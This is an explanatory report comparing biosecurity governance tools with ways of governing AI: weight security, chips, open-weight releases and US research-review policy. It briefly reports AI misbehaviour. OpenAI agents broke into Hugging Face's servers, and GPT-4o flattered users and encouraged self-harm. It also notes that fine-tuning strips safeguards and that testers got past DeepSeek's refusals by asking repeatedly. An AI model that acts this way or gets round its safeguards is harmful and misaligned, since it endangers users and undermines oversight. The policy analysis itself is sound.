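# Biosecurity governance tools as templates for governing general-purpose AI

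## The tools biosecurity uses and why they are proposed for AI

Biosecurity governance is the set of laws, guidelines, review procedures and professional customs that governments, universities, companies and journals use to try to keep dangerous biological agents, and the knowledge of how to make them, from causing harm. Since the late 2010s, researchers, think tanks and at least one AI company have used parts of it as models for governing artificial intelligence. Some focus on software that designs proteins or genomes, while others would apply the same tools to AI in general, including chatbots and coding assistants whose ordinary uses have nothing to do with biology.

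### Biosafety, biosecurity and dual use

Biosafety means protecting people and the environment from accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release, for example by using a sealed cabinet to keep a virus away from a technician's face. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents and knowledge, for example by locking a freezer and running a background check on the person with the key. Many measures do both. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, gives the example of tracking dangerous materials, which makes theft harder and also keeps untrained people away from them. According to GovAI, laboratory accidents are frequent and usually minor, while misuse is rarer and often more severe.

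Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 that covers catastrophes caused by people deliberately misusing a model and by models acting on their own against their designers' intent. Misuse corresponds well enough to biosecurity threats, but an autonomous model is a looser match for a laboratory accident, because a leaked virus cannot plan.

Both fields are hard to govern because they are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, material or machine can serve good or harmful ends. Biologists use the narrower term dual-use research of concern (DURC) for legitimate life-sciences research whose results someone could foreseeably misuse to cause serious harm. In a much-cited example from chemistry, researchers took a drug-discovery model that steered away from toxic molecules and reversed its objective so that it steered towards them. Within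 hours it had produced tens of thousands of candidates (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts the number above 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that the system predicted to be at least as deadly. A laboratory would still have had to make and test the compounds, but the researchers needed no new knowledge to repurpose the model for weapons.

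### General-purpose models, weights and compute

General-purpose AI means a model that can do many kinds of task, such as a large language model that drafts letters, writes code and answers chemistry questions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, by contrast, was built for one task, predicting how proteins fold. The same abilities in a general-purpose model can have both good and bad uses. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, helps defenders patch them and attackers exploit them, though Anderljung and colleagues think defenders may gain more.

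Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and, with further training, change what it does. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, such as Meta's Llama-7B. In *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues looked at the twenty biological AI models with the most training compute and found that one was a modified version of Llama-7B, a general-purpose language model.

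Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Regulators are interested in it because they can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*).

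### Five tools

In research review, a committee, often at the scientist's own institution, considers a project's possible results before an experiment starts and decides whether the project should go ahead, change or stop. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) explains that the US rule on dual-use research depends on whether a scientist could have "reasonably anticipated" that the work would produce a more infectious pathogen. The most disputed cases come from gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties.

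Agent lists with licences control access to materials. A government lists the pathogens and toxins it considers most dangerous, and nobody may hold them without registering first. The United States calls these select agents. Examples from the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which runs the scheme, include the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and the toxin ricin. The program's rules cover possession, use and transfer, so they also apply to an institution that only stores a sample.

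Order and customer screening applies to individual transactions. Biologists can buy DNA and RNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks who the customer is and compares the order with sequences of concern before making or shipping anything. Sequences of concern are stretches of DNA or RNA that screening rules link to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Banks do something similar under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to verify a client's identity and judge the risk of serving them.

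Containment levels apply to facilities. The four biosafety levels (BSLs) are sets of standards for a laboratory's practices, equipment and building, ranging from BSL-1 for the least hazardous work to BSL-4 for the most. A laboratory that wants to handle a more dangerous pathogen therefore needs stricter practices and a building that meets a higher standard.

Information norms are customs that scientists, editors and funders have developed about when to leave a method out of a paper or withhold a result from publication. They address information hazards, the risks that arise from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Pannu and colleagues, most of whom work on biosecurity, warn that attempts to restrict the flow of scientific information face severe practical and legal obstacles, especially in biology.

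These tools differ a good deal in legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes US oversight as a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance, and finds no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties outside the Select Agent Program. The World Health Organization's 2022 framework, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites, also divides responsibility among scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers and governments. A proposal to govern AI "like biology" can therefore mean anything from a criminal statute to a voluntary practice among journal editors.

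### Who wants to borrow them, and why

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the idea early, listing among its open questions which norms from other dual-use fields apply to AI. Most of the detailed proposals date from 2023 or later. Some come from biosecurity specialists who saw AI entering their field. Several of the researchers on the two papers by Pannu, Bloomfield and their colleagues are based at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Other proposals come from people in AI who were looking for precedents. GovAI researchers helped lead the work on *Frontier AI Regulation*. At the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Anderson-Samways and Acharya studied the select agent programme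 for its lessons in *Catching bugs* (2023). Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on biosafety levels.

When Johns Hopkins and NTI propose biosecurity tools for AI, they are barely drawing an analogy. A model that could help someone make a virus more transmissible would pose a danger that biologists have studied for years, and Pannu and colleagues argue that the people who test AI models should use that experience. Anderljung and colleagues consider a wider set of dangers, including cyberattacks, mass disinformation and models that evade human control. Knowing a lot about viruses is little help with these. If biology has something to offer here, it is the design of its institutions, and the argument for borrowing that design has to rest on features that the two technologies share.

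The similarity cited most often is that biology and AI are both dual-use. Neither field can ban what is dangerous without losing medicines, vaccines or useful software, so both need ways to distinguish between uses or users, and biology has done this for longer. But dual use is a weak reason to turn to biology in particular, because chemicals, cryptography and nuclear technology are also dual-use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models, rather than biological ones, dominate the AI governance literature, especially on global catastrophe.

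A second reason is that the private sector has more expertise than government. Anderson-Samways and Acharya put the lack of AI expertise in government first among the difficulties that any AI regulator will face, and say that research on dangerous pathogens shares the problem "to some extent". They add that the US government may find microbiologists easier to hire than AI engineers, because it funds much of the life sciences, runs important institutions in the field and offers salaries closer to what its scientists earn elsewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers of biological AI models, for their part, often lack expertise in biosecurity, and give this as one reason why voluntary checks are insufficient.

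Both fields also face extreme risks of very uncertain size. Experts disagree about how dangerous an engineered pathogen would be before anyone has made it. Developers of large AI models similarly struggle with abilities that appear unexpectedly, and Anthropic has compared the situation to a car industry in which any new car model might turn out to have a dangerous power that nobody designed. This is probably the closest resemblance between the fields. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to copy biology's tools, because Anderson-Samways and Acharya judge that the select agent programme, the most enforceable of those tools in the United States, handles uncertain extreme risks poorly.

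The remaining reason concerns timing. Most regulation of risky products applies when a company wants to sell something. A car design harms nobody, and a drug needs approval before it reaches the pharmacy. A pathogen, by contrast, is dangerous as soon as it is in the laboratory, whatever the scientist intends. Anderljung and colleagues think the most capable AI models resemble the pathogen in this respect, because someone can steal or leak a model before its release, and companies use new models internally and test them with outside workers well before the public sees them. They cite experimental aircraft and select agents as two of the few American cases in which people need official permission at the research stage. The argument is strong for anyone who already accepts that some models are dangerous in themselves, but much weaker for someone who thinks the harm lies in what people later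 do with them. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for AI developers, concede that such rules can burden research and strengthen the companies already in the lead.

Synthetic biology and AI both move fast, but their safety levels differ in how quickly they change. Anthropic expected to revise its AI safety levels quickly and contrasted them with the "relatively stable" system of biosafety levels.

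### What a tool needs in order to work

These reasons show that AI and biology are hard to govern in similar ways, but they don't yet show that a tool from one field would work in the other. That depends on what each tool requires and whether AI provides it. Biosecurity tools rely on five things.

Some biosecurity tools need a physical object. A pathogen sample sits in a vial in a freezer at a specific address, and an inspector can ask to see it. In AI, the obvious candidates for such an object are computer chips and model weights, though a thief can copy the weights and leave the owner's file in place.

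Other tools depend on a step that someone can watch. Screening works, to the extent that it does, because someone with a dangerous sequence on a computer must still turn it into a molecule, and commonly orders the molecule from a company. Policy writers call a step a chokepoint when every route to a capability must pass through it and few suppliers control it. Very large training runs might be a chokepoint for AI, and so might the servers through which companies sell access to their models.

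Officials can list only hazards that are already known. They could list anthrax because its effects were understood. Research review requires less prior knowledge, because reviewers have to anticipate an outcome but need not have seen it before. They still cannot assess an experiment if nobody can foresee what it will produce. Applying research review to AI therefore raises the question of how much a developer can know about a model before training it.

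Licences, reviews and containment rules all need an accountable institution, such as a university with a biosafety committee or a company that can lose its registration. Biology has gaps too, because the American dual-use policy binds only institutions that take federal money. A large AI company is at least as easy to find as a university, but somebody who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it at home is harder to find.

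Norms about what information to publish work only if the research community shares them, because one laboratory achieves little by withholding a method that another publishes. Bloomfield and colleagues note that academic developers of biological models routinely publish the models' weights, so the prevailing norm in that part of AI favours release.

No tool needs all five conditions. A screening company can work without any agreement among scientists about publication, and an editor can reject a paper without knowing who owns which vial. Law can also create some of the conditions where they are missing. Before the select agent rules, the United States had no nationwide regulation of the laboratories that used these agents. The duty to register gave each laboratory someone who had to answer for them. A legislature could do the same for AI developers, but it could not make a file as hard to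 copy as a vial or tell a developer in advance what a model will be able to do.

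## Pathogens, DNA and model weights as things to be controlled

Some biosecurity tools need a physical object to control, and whether they can work for AI depends on how models and chips behave as objects. A pathogen sample is a living culture or a frozen or dried stock. A DNA sequence, as data, is the string of letters that describes a gene or a whole genome, and synthetic DNA is the molecule a supplier makes from that string. The AI counterparts are model weights and AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run models.

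| | Pathogen sample | DNA sequence as data | Synthetic DNA | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does keeping it take? | Trained staff, a safe laboratory and usually a freezer | Any computer, or paper | A tube and a freezer | A few terabytes of disk | A dry room, plus a lot of power and cooling when in use |
| Does it decay? | Most samples die outside cold storage, but anthrax spores can survive for decades | No | Slowly | No, though newer models overtake it | It wears out or becomes obsolete within years |
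| Can anyone detect it in transit? | Hardly, because a dangerous amount can be tiny | No | Hardly | Perhaps on the owner's network, because the file is large | Sometimes, because large shipments are bulky |
| Can anyone count it? | Vials yes, organisms no | No | Orders yes, later copies no | Only on the owner's servers | Yes, one by one |
| Can the holder copy it? | Yes, by growing it, with occasional mutations | Yes, exactly and for nothing | Yes, in an ordinary biology laboratory | Yes, exactly and within hours | No, only a few advanced factories can make more |
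| Can anyone recall it? | Only from known holders who cooperate | No | Only from known customers | No, once a copy is outside | Yes in principle, and a cloud company can cut off a user |

Sequence data and model weights are alike in most rows of the table, but sequence data is much harder to guard because it is so much smaller. Poliovirus has a genome of about 7,500 letters, which fills two or three printed pages. A large model takes up a terabyte or more, well over a hundred million times as much. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, says this size helps the defender, because a company has a better chance of noticing or stopping the theft of terabytes.

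### Are pathogens scarce?

Many pathogens are less scarce than people often suggest when they contrast them with model weights. Smallpox virus is scarce, since only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold it. But the bacterium that causes anthrax lives in soil on several continents, and each Ebola outbreak is a new source of that virus. Anyone with a live sample of a pathogen and the right laboratory can also grow more.

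Pathogens are hard to account for because they grow. If a technician takes a trace of material from a vial and cultures it elsewhere, the vial will still be in its rack at the next inventory and the count will be correct. Licensing schemes for dangerous agents require such inventories, which can reveal a missing vial but cannot prove that nobody has regrown the contents of the others. In this respect pathogens are more like computer files than the usual contrast between them suggests, because both can be copied while the original stays in place.

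Fissile material is a better example of scarcity. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium do not multiply, and making more takes enrichment plants or reactors that are expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors can therefore weigh what enters and leaves a plant and treat a shortfall larger than the measurement error as a sign of possible diversion, a form of accounting that has no equivalent in biology.

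The difficulty of working with pathogens has probably limited their spread more than scarcity has. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) describes the equipment, materials and laboratory experience an attacker would need as formidable barriers, and cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. That number is a rough guess, but the group would still be small if the true number were several times higher.

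Much of this skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. Chan and colleagues report a randomised trial that tested whether a chatbot could make up for the lack of it. The 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of producing a virus, and some of them had help from mid-2025 language models. The models did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, although those who had them made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

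Researchers disagree about how much of that result tacit skill explains. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Bad advice may therefore have been part of the barrier, and better models could remove that part. The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Chan and colleagues report a 2026 study in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-only tasks as novices with internet access alone.

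### From sample to sequence

A skilled laboratory no longer needs a sample of some viruses to make them. In 2002, a group led by Eckard Wimmer at Stony Brook University reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using the published genome sequence. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of DNA orders back to that demonstration.

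Viruses much larger than poliovirus can also be made from purchased DNA. In work that became public in 2017, David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta ordered DNA fragments from a commercial supplier and used them to make horsepox virus, whose genome is nearly thirty times as long as poliovirus's. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox and had apparently died out in nature. The team presented the work as a step towards a better vaccine, and critics replied that it also showed that someone could make smallpox in a similar way. Scientists had published the smallpox genome in the 1990s, before anyone had built any virus from its genetic sequence, and it could not be withdrawn afterwards.

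Before researchers built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, a government that wanted to keep the smallpox virus out of other hands could concentrate on the two laboratories that officially store it. Now it also has to worry about the published genome, the companies that sell DNA and the number of people with the skill to build the virus from them. Controlling bacteria still mostly means controlling samples, because bacterial genomes usually run to millions of letters and only a few specialist groups have built one.

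Even for viruses, however, the sequence file has no effect until someone makes the molecule, and suppliers screen orders at that step. Model weights need only be loaded onto suitable chips to give a working model, so access to those chips is AI's closest equivalent to the synthesis step.

### Copying a model

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1.05 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Transferring it takes about 2.3 hours at one gigabit per second, 14 minutes at ten gigabits per second, and a little under a day on a home connection at 100 megabits per second.

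Model weights can be copied exactly, any number of times. Whoever receives a copy can compute a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and compare it with the checksum of the original. If the two match, the files are virtually certain to be identical. Viruses and bacteria, however, mutate as they multiply, so a laboratory that keeps regrowing a strain has to check whether it has changed.

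These times assume that the thief has the whole connection and nobody notices. If the owner limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take nearly ten days. A limit like this gives the security team time to react and makes a large file harder to steal than a genome sequence, which would transfer in a fraction of a second.

### Running the copy

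RAND names two things that a thief would still need. The first is the model's architecture, the design of the network that the weights fit into. RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights, because the description is short and many employees have to know it, and a thief might also infer it from the weights. The second is the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024. Reported training costs were then $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so a thief avoids almost all of the expense.

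The hardware is still an obstacle for individuals. To run at a useful speed, a model generally has to fit in its chips' fast memory. Nvidia's widely used H200 AI chip has 141 gigabytes, so the 1.05-terabyte model just fits on eight H200s, leaving little room for the data it processes. An eight-chip server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and draws about ten kilowatts under load. A company or government can easily buy one, and an individual can rent one by the hour. Serving millions of users, or running many thousands of copies at once, requires a data centre.

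The skill needed to run a model is easier to acquire than the skill needed to grow a virus. Free software already spreads published models across several chips, although a stolen model with an unpublished architecture would take more work to run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper on regulating AI through hardware, estimates that someone with moderate expertise in machine learning could use released weights without doing the computing needed for training.

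Running a capable model also takes less hardware over time. Users can store a model's numbers less precisely, which shrinks the file and the memory it needs but lowers its quality somewhat. According to an August 2025 finding in *Open-weight models*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. This does not mean that a stolen frontier model would run on a home computer, but someone willing to wait a year may be able to get similar performance without stealing one.

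Even large open models can be cheap to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares what several models cost at advertised prices when carrying out a long simulated attack on a computer network. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

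### Releases that nobody can take back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair safeguards and switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over any copy that someone has downloaded.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. It could publish a corrected version, but the copies people had already downloaded would still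 work.

Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Sometimes no modification is necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, which leaves highly motivated attackers as the main concern.

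Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a biological model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers then restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on data from 110 such viruses, although the resulting performance was modest. Casper and colleagues still think filtering is promising, especially when developers remove an entire scientific field. But they expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome.

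Permanence is also one of the attractions of open weights. AISI notes that users get a dependable base that no provider can alter or withdraw, and can keep their data on their own machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead. Biologists who publish the genome of a new virus face a similar tradeoff, since the sequence helps vaccine makers but nobody can take it back.

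### How far open models trail closed ones

Keeping a closed model's weights secret protects less once an open model can do the same things. The usual measure of the gap is the time between a closed model reaching a score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. On an index combining many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 analysis. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) put the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

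The gap between open-weight and closed models is somewhat wider in cybersecurity. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and from just under seven months earlier on simulated networks. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

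The available comparison for biology dates from August 2025, when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on questions about the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting that biological work requires. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. The best models of either kind came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A written test cannot show whether someone could carry out the work with a model's help.

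Reports from late 2026 disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* says it is, and notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a broad index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and warns that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. A single benchmark in one profession is weak evidence against the broader index, but Artificial Analysis had just changed the index in ways that slightly lowered the Chinese scores.

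If open models continue to trail closed ones by three to nine months, keeping a closed model's weights secret delays wide access to its abilities by only that long, unless developers of open models also withhold their weights. AISI describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare. It also cautions that open models may not reproduce the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

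### How well companies guard unreleased weights

RAND counted one certain case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

After interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, national security agencies and the security industry, RAND defined five security levels by the type of attacker each could stop. A system at the third level (SL3) can probably hold off criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fourth level should withstand most standard operations by the most capable state agencies, and the fifth should withstand most of their top-priority operations.

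Companies do not publish their security level, so outsiders have to guess. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the release of Mythos Preview, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If these estimates are right, the leading developers could not reliably stop a determined government from stealing a model's weights.

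The essay also lists reported lapses at Anthropic in 2026. In March, a configuration error revealed information about Mythos Preview early. In April, a group of unauthorised users reached the model through a contractor's access on the day the company opened a limited release. Because the weights stay on the server, the developer can cut off such users once it notices them, which it could not do if someone stole the weights.

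The larger concern in the essay is the models that companies use only internally. Some have no safeguards, because safety researchers need to see what a model will do without them, and others have extra training meant to bring out dangerous abilities. A thief would prefer these versions to the public one. The essay credits Anthropic with limiting outgoing bandwidth, but the company enforces the limits in its network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for enforcing them in hardware.

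Guarding the weights does not protect the algorithmic insights behind them, the discoveries that make training work better, which a later RAND report covers. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights are also in documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation. An outsider can also copy some of a model's ability without entering the company, by collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Like the poliovirus synthesis, distillation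 does not require access to the original, although a distilled model only approximates it.

### Chips as AI's scarce material

One reply is that AI does have a scarce material, chips, and that regulators should control those instead of the files. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares open weights with encryption software, which anyone can pass on, and argues that export controls work reasonably well when the controlled thing is physical and traceable. It would therefore move much of the control to hardware. Chips fit that description because few companies can make the advanced ones, the owner of a chip cannot make another from it, and an inspector can count them in a data centre. Thresholds based on training compute depend on the same physical facts.

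*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* develops the comparison between chips and uranium and acknowledges its limits. Chips give off no radiation, so customs officers have more trouble finding them. The enrichment analogy is also inexact because chips do the processing, and the material they process is data. The most serious gap is that nothing in nuclear proliferation corresponds to releasing a model's weights. A state that acquires enriched uranium has only that amount, whereas anyone can use the weights from one company's training run once they are published.

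Recent events are a partial test of chip controls. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers had been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia and that the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, then reportedly delayed releases for lack of computing power, while data centres in the region had capacity to spare. This suggests that the controls limit training and have to cover remote access as well as shipments. DeepSeek, meanwhile, has been moving its software to Huawei chips. Uranium, by contrast, has no substitute except plutonium, which is just as hard to make.

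So the reply holds for training new models and running them on a large scale, but mostly fails for a model that is already public. In biology the closest counterpart to a chip may be the fermenter, the vessel factories use to grow microbes in bulk. The Australia Group, an informal club of states that coordinates export controls, restricts larger fermenters because they are useful for producing an agent in quantity. The restriction makes mass production harder but does nothing about a vial of the agent that someone already has.

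## Reviewing risky research before it starts

Research review happens before a dangerous pathogen or model exists, whereas controls on samples, weights and chips apply to things that already exist. US agencies have formally reviewed dual-use biology since 2012, and the government has rewritten the rules several times, most recently in July 2026. Each time, officials have had to decide how sure a reviewer must be about the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. Anyone who wants to review AI projects in the same way has to decide this too.

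### How a review works

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) contains the current rules. They keep the sequence of steps that American universities have followed in some form since the mid-2010s and add checks to each one.

Before applying for federal money, the scientist who leads the project, known as the principal investigator, must decide whether the work could produce any of the outcomes that worry the government and confirm the answer in writing. If the answer is yes or perhaps, the project goes to a university committee, which must have at least five members who know enough biology to judge it and have no conflict of interest. The committee and the investigator together write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. A separate university official certifies that the application is truthful.

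The funding agency then checks the application for risks that the investigator missed. If it wants to fund a borderline project, it asks for a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and sends both to a federal review body. That body has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the agency makes the final decision.

The conditions on funding for such a project can include changes to the experiment, limits on who may enter the laboratory or handle the materials, stronger cybersecurity, and a warning to journal editors before the team submits a paper. The university committee checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan. If the work starts to look like it may meet the definition of banned research, the investigator must stop and report it within 24 hours.

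Most of this sequence depends on the investigator's first answer, because a committee cannot assess a project that nobody brings to it. An investigator who answers yes can expect months of delay or a refusal, which is a reason to answer no. The 2026 policy partly addresses this by letting the federal review body audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

### From the Fink report to the 2024 policy

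In 2004 a US National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserve discussion and review before anyone carries them out: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon.

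The government made the idea a requirement eight years later, in 2012, during a dispute over experiments with H5N1 bird flu. It told agencies to search the research they funded for projects that combined one of 15 listed agents with one of seven experimental effects. A 2014 policy also required university investigators to flag such projects and university committees to assess them.

Meanwhile, officials built a second system for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework under which a panel would review proposals likely to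 create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential.

Few public counts exist of the projects these systems caught. The HHS panel reviewed only three projects in its first few years, and two of those were influenza projects that the pause had halted. No national total seems to exist for the projects that university committees flagged or changed under the 2014 policy. The HHS panel may have reviewed so few projects because very few scientists propose such work, or because investigators and agencies decided that most borderline projects did not qualify and did not refer them. The 2026 policy requires the federal review body to publish a yearly report on its recommendations, and these reports may eventually show which explanation is right.

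By the early 2020s a project could fall under several policies at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes some as binding and others as advisory, some as limited to select agents and others to federally funded work. In May 2024 the government merged the dual-use policies and the 2017 framework into one policy with two categories. The first covered dual-use research of concern and listed nine experimental outcomes. The second, which was stricter, covered pathogens with pandemic potential and listed four. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the new policy greatly increased the number of agents and experiments that needed review.

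Universities hardly had a chance to use the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules applied in the meantime. NIH began to suspend or terminate funding under an interim definition. The definition, reproduced in a University of Maine notice, covered research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making the agent more harmful or more transmissible. The permanent replacement appeared more than ten months after the deadline.

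### Seven outcomes instead of a list of agents

The 2026 policy classes research with a biological agent as dangerous gain-of-function research if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (cells built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules);
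2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing the species or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

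Almost all of this is old. The outcomes closely match the seven effects in the 2012 policy, and the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the new rules, traces most of them to the Fink report. The main change is that the government dropped the list of agents. The 2012 rules did not cover experiments that made an unlisted virus more contagious. The new rules cover any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing, and they exclude trivial cases by requiring significant consequences.

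The policy sorts projects by how likely a dangerous outcome is. If the risk is substantial, or the outcome is the aim, the work can't receive federal funding. If relevant experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", the project counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research and goes to the federal review body. If the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely, the investigator may proceed. The policy gives no percentages for these categories. A project that passes bird flu through ferrets to see whether it adapts to them would probably fall under the funding ban, because the team is looking for adaptation. Growing the same virus to make a vaccine might only need review, since a dangerous mutation would be an accident.

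The review body also has a narrower job than the HHS panel had. The panel could approve a dangerous experiment if the benefits justified it, but the new body has to establish that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and the plan for reducing risks has to keep it from becoming that. Under a footnote, officials are still to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Agency heads can also ask for a 30-day review in an emergency or for national security if they think the benefits exceed the risks. It is unclear how these provisions fit with a flat ban.

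The ban covers only federally funded research. A university that receives federal life-sciences money must also look for such work among its privately funded projects and report it every year, while the government only encourages companies without federal money to do something similar. Extending the ban to everyone would require legislation. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a U.S. Senate committee sent to the full chamber in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. GAO, the congressional audit office, describes it as one of several recent proposals, another of which would ban federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function work.

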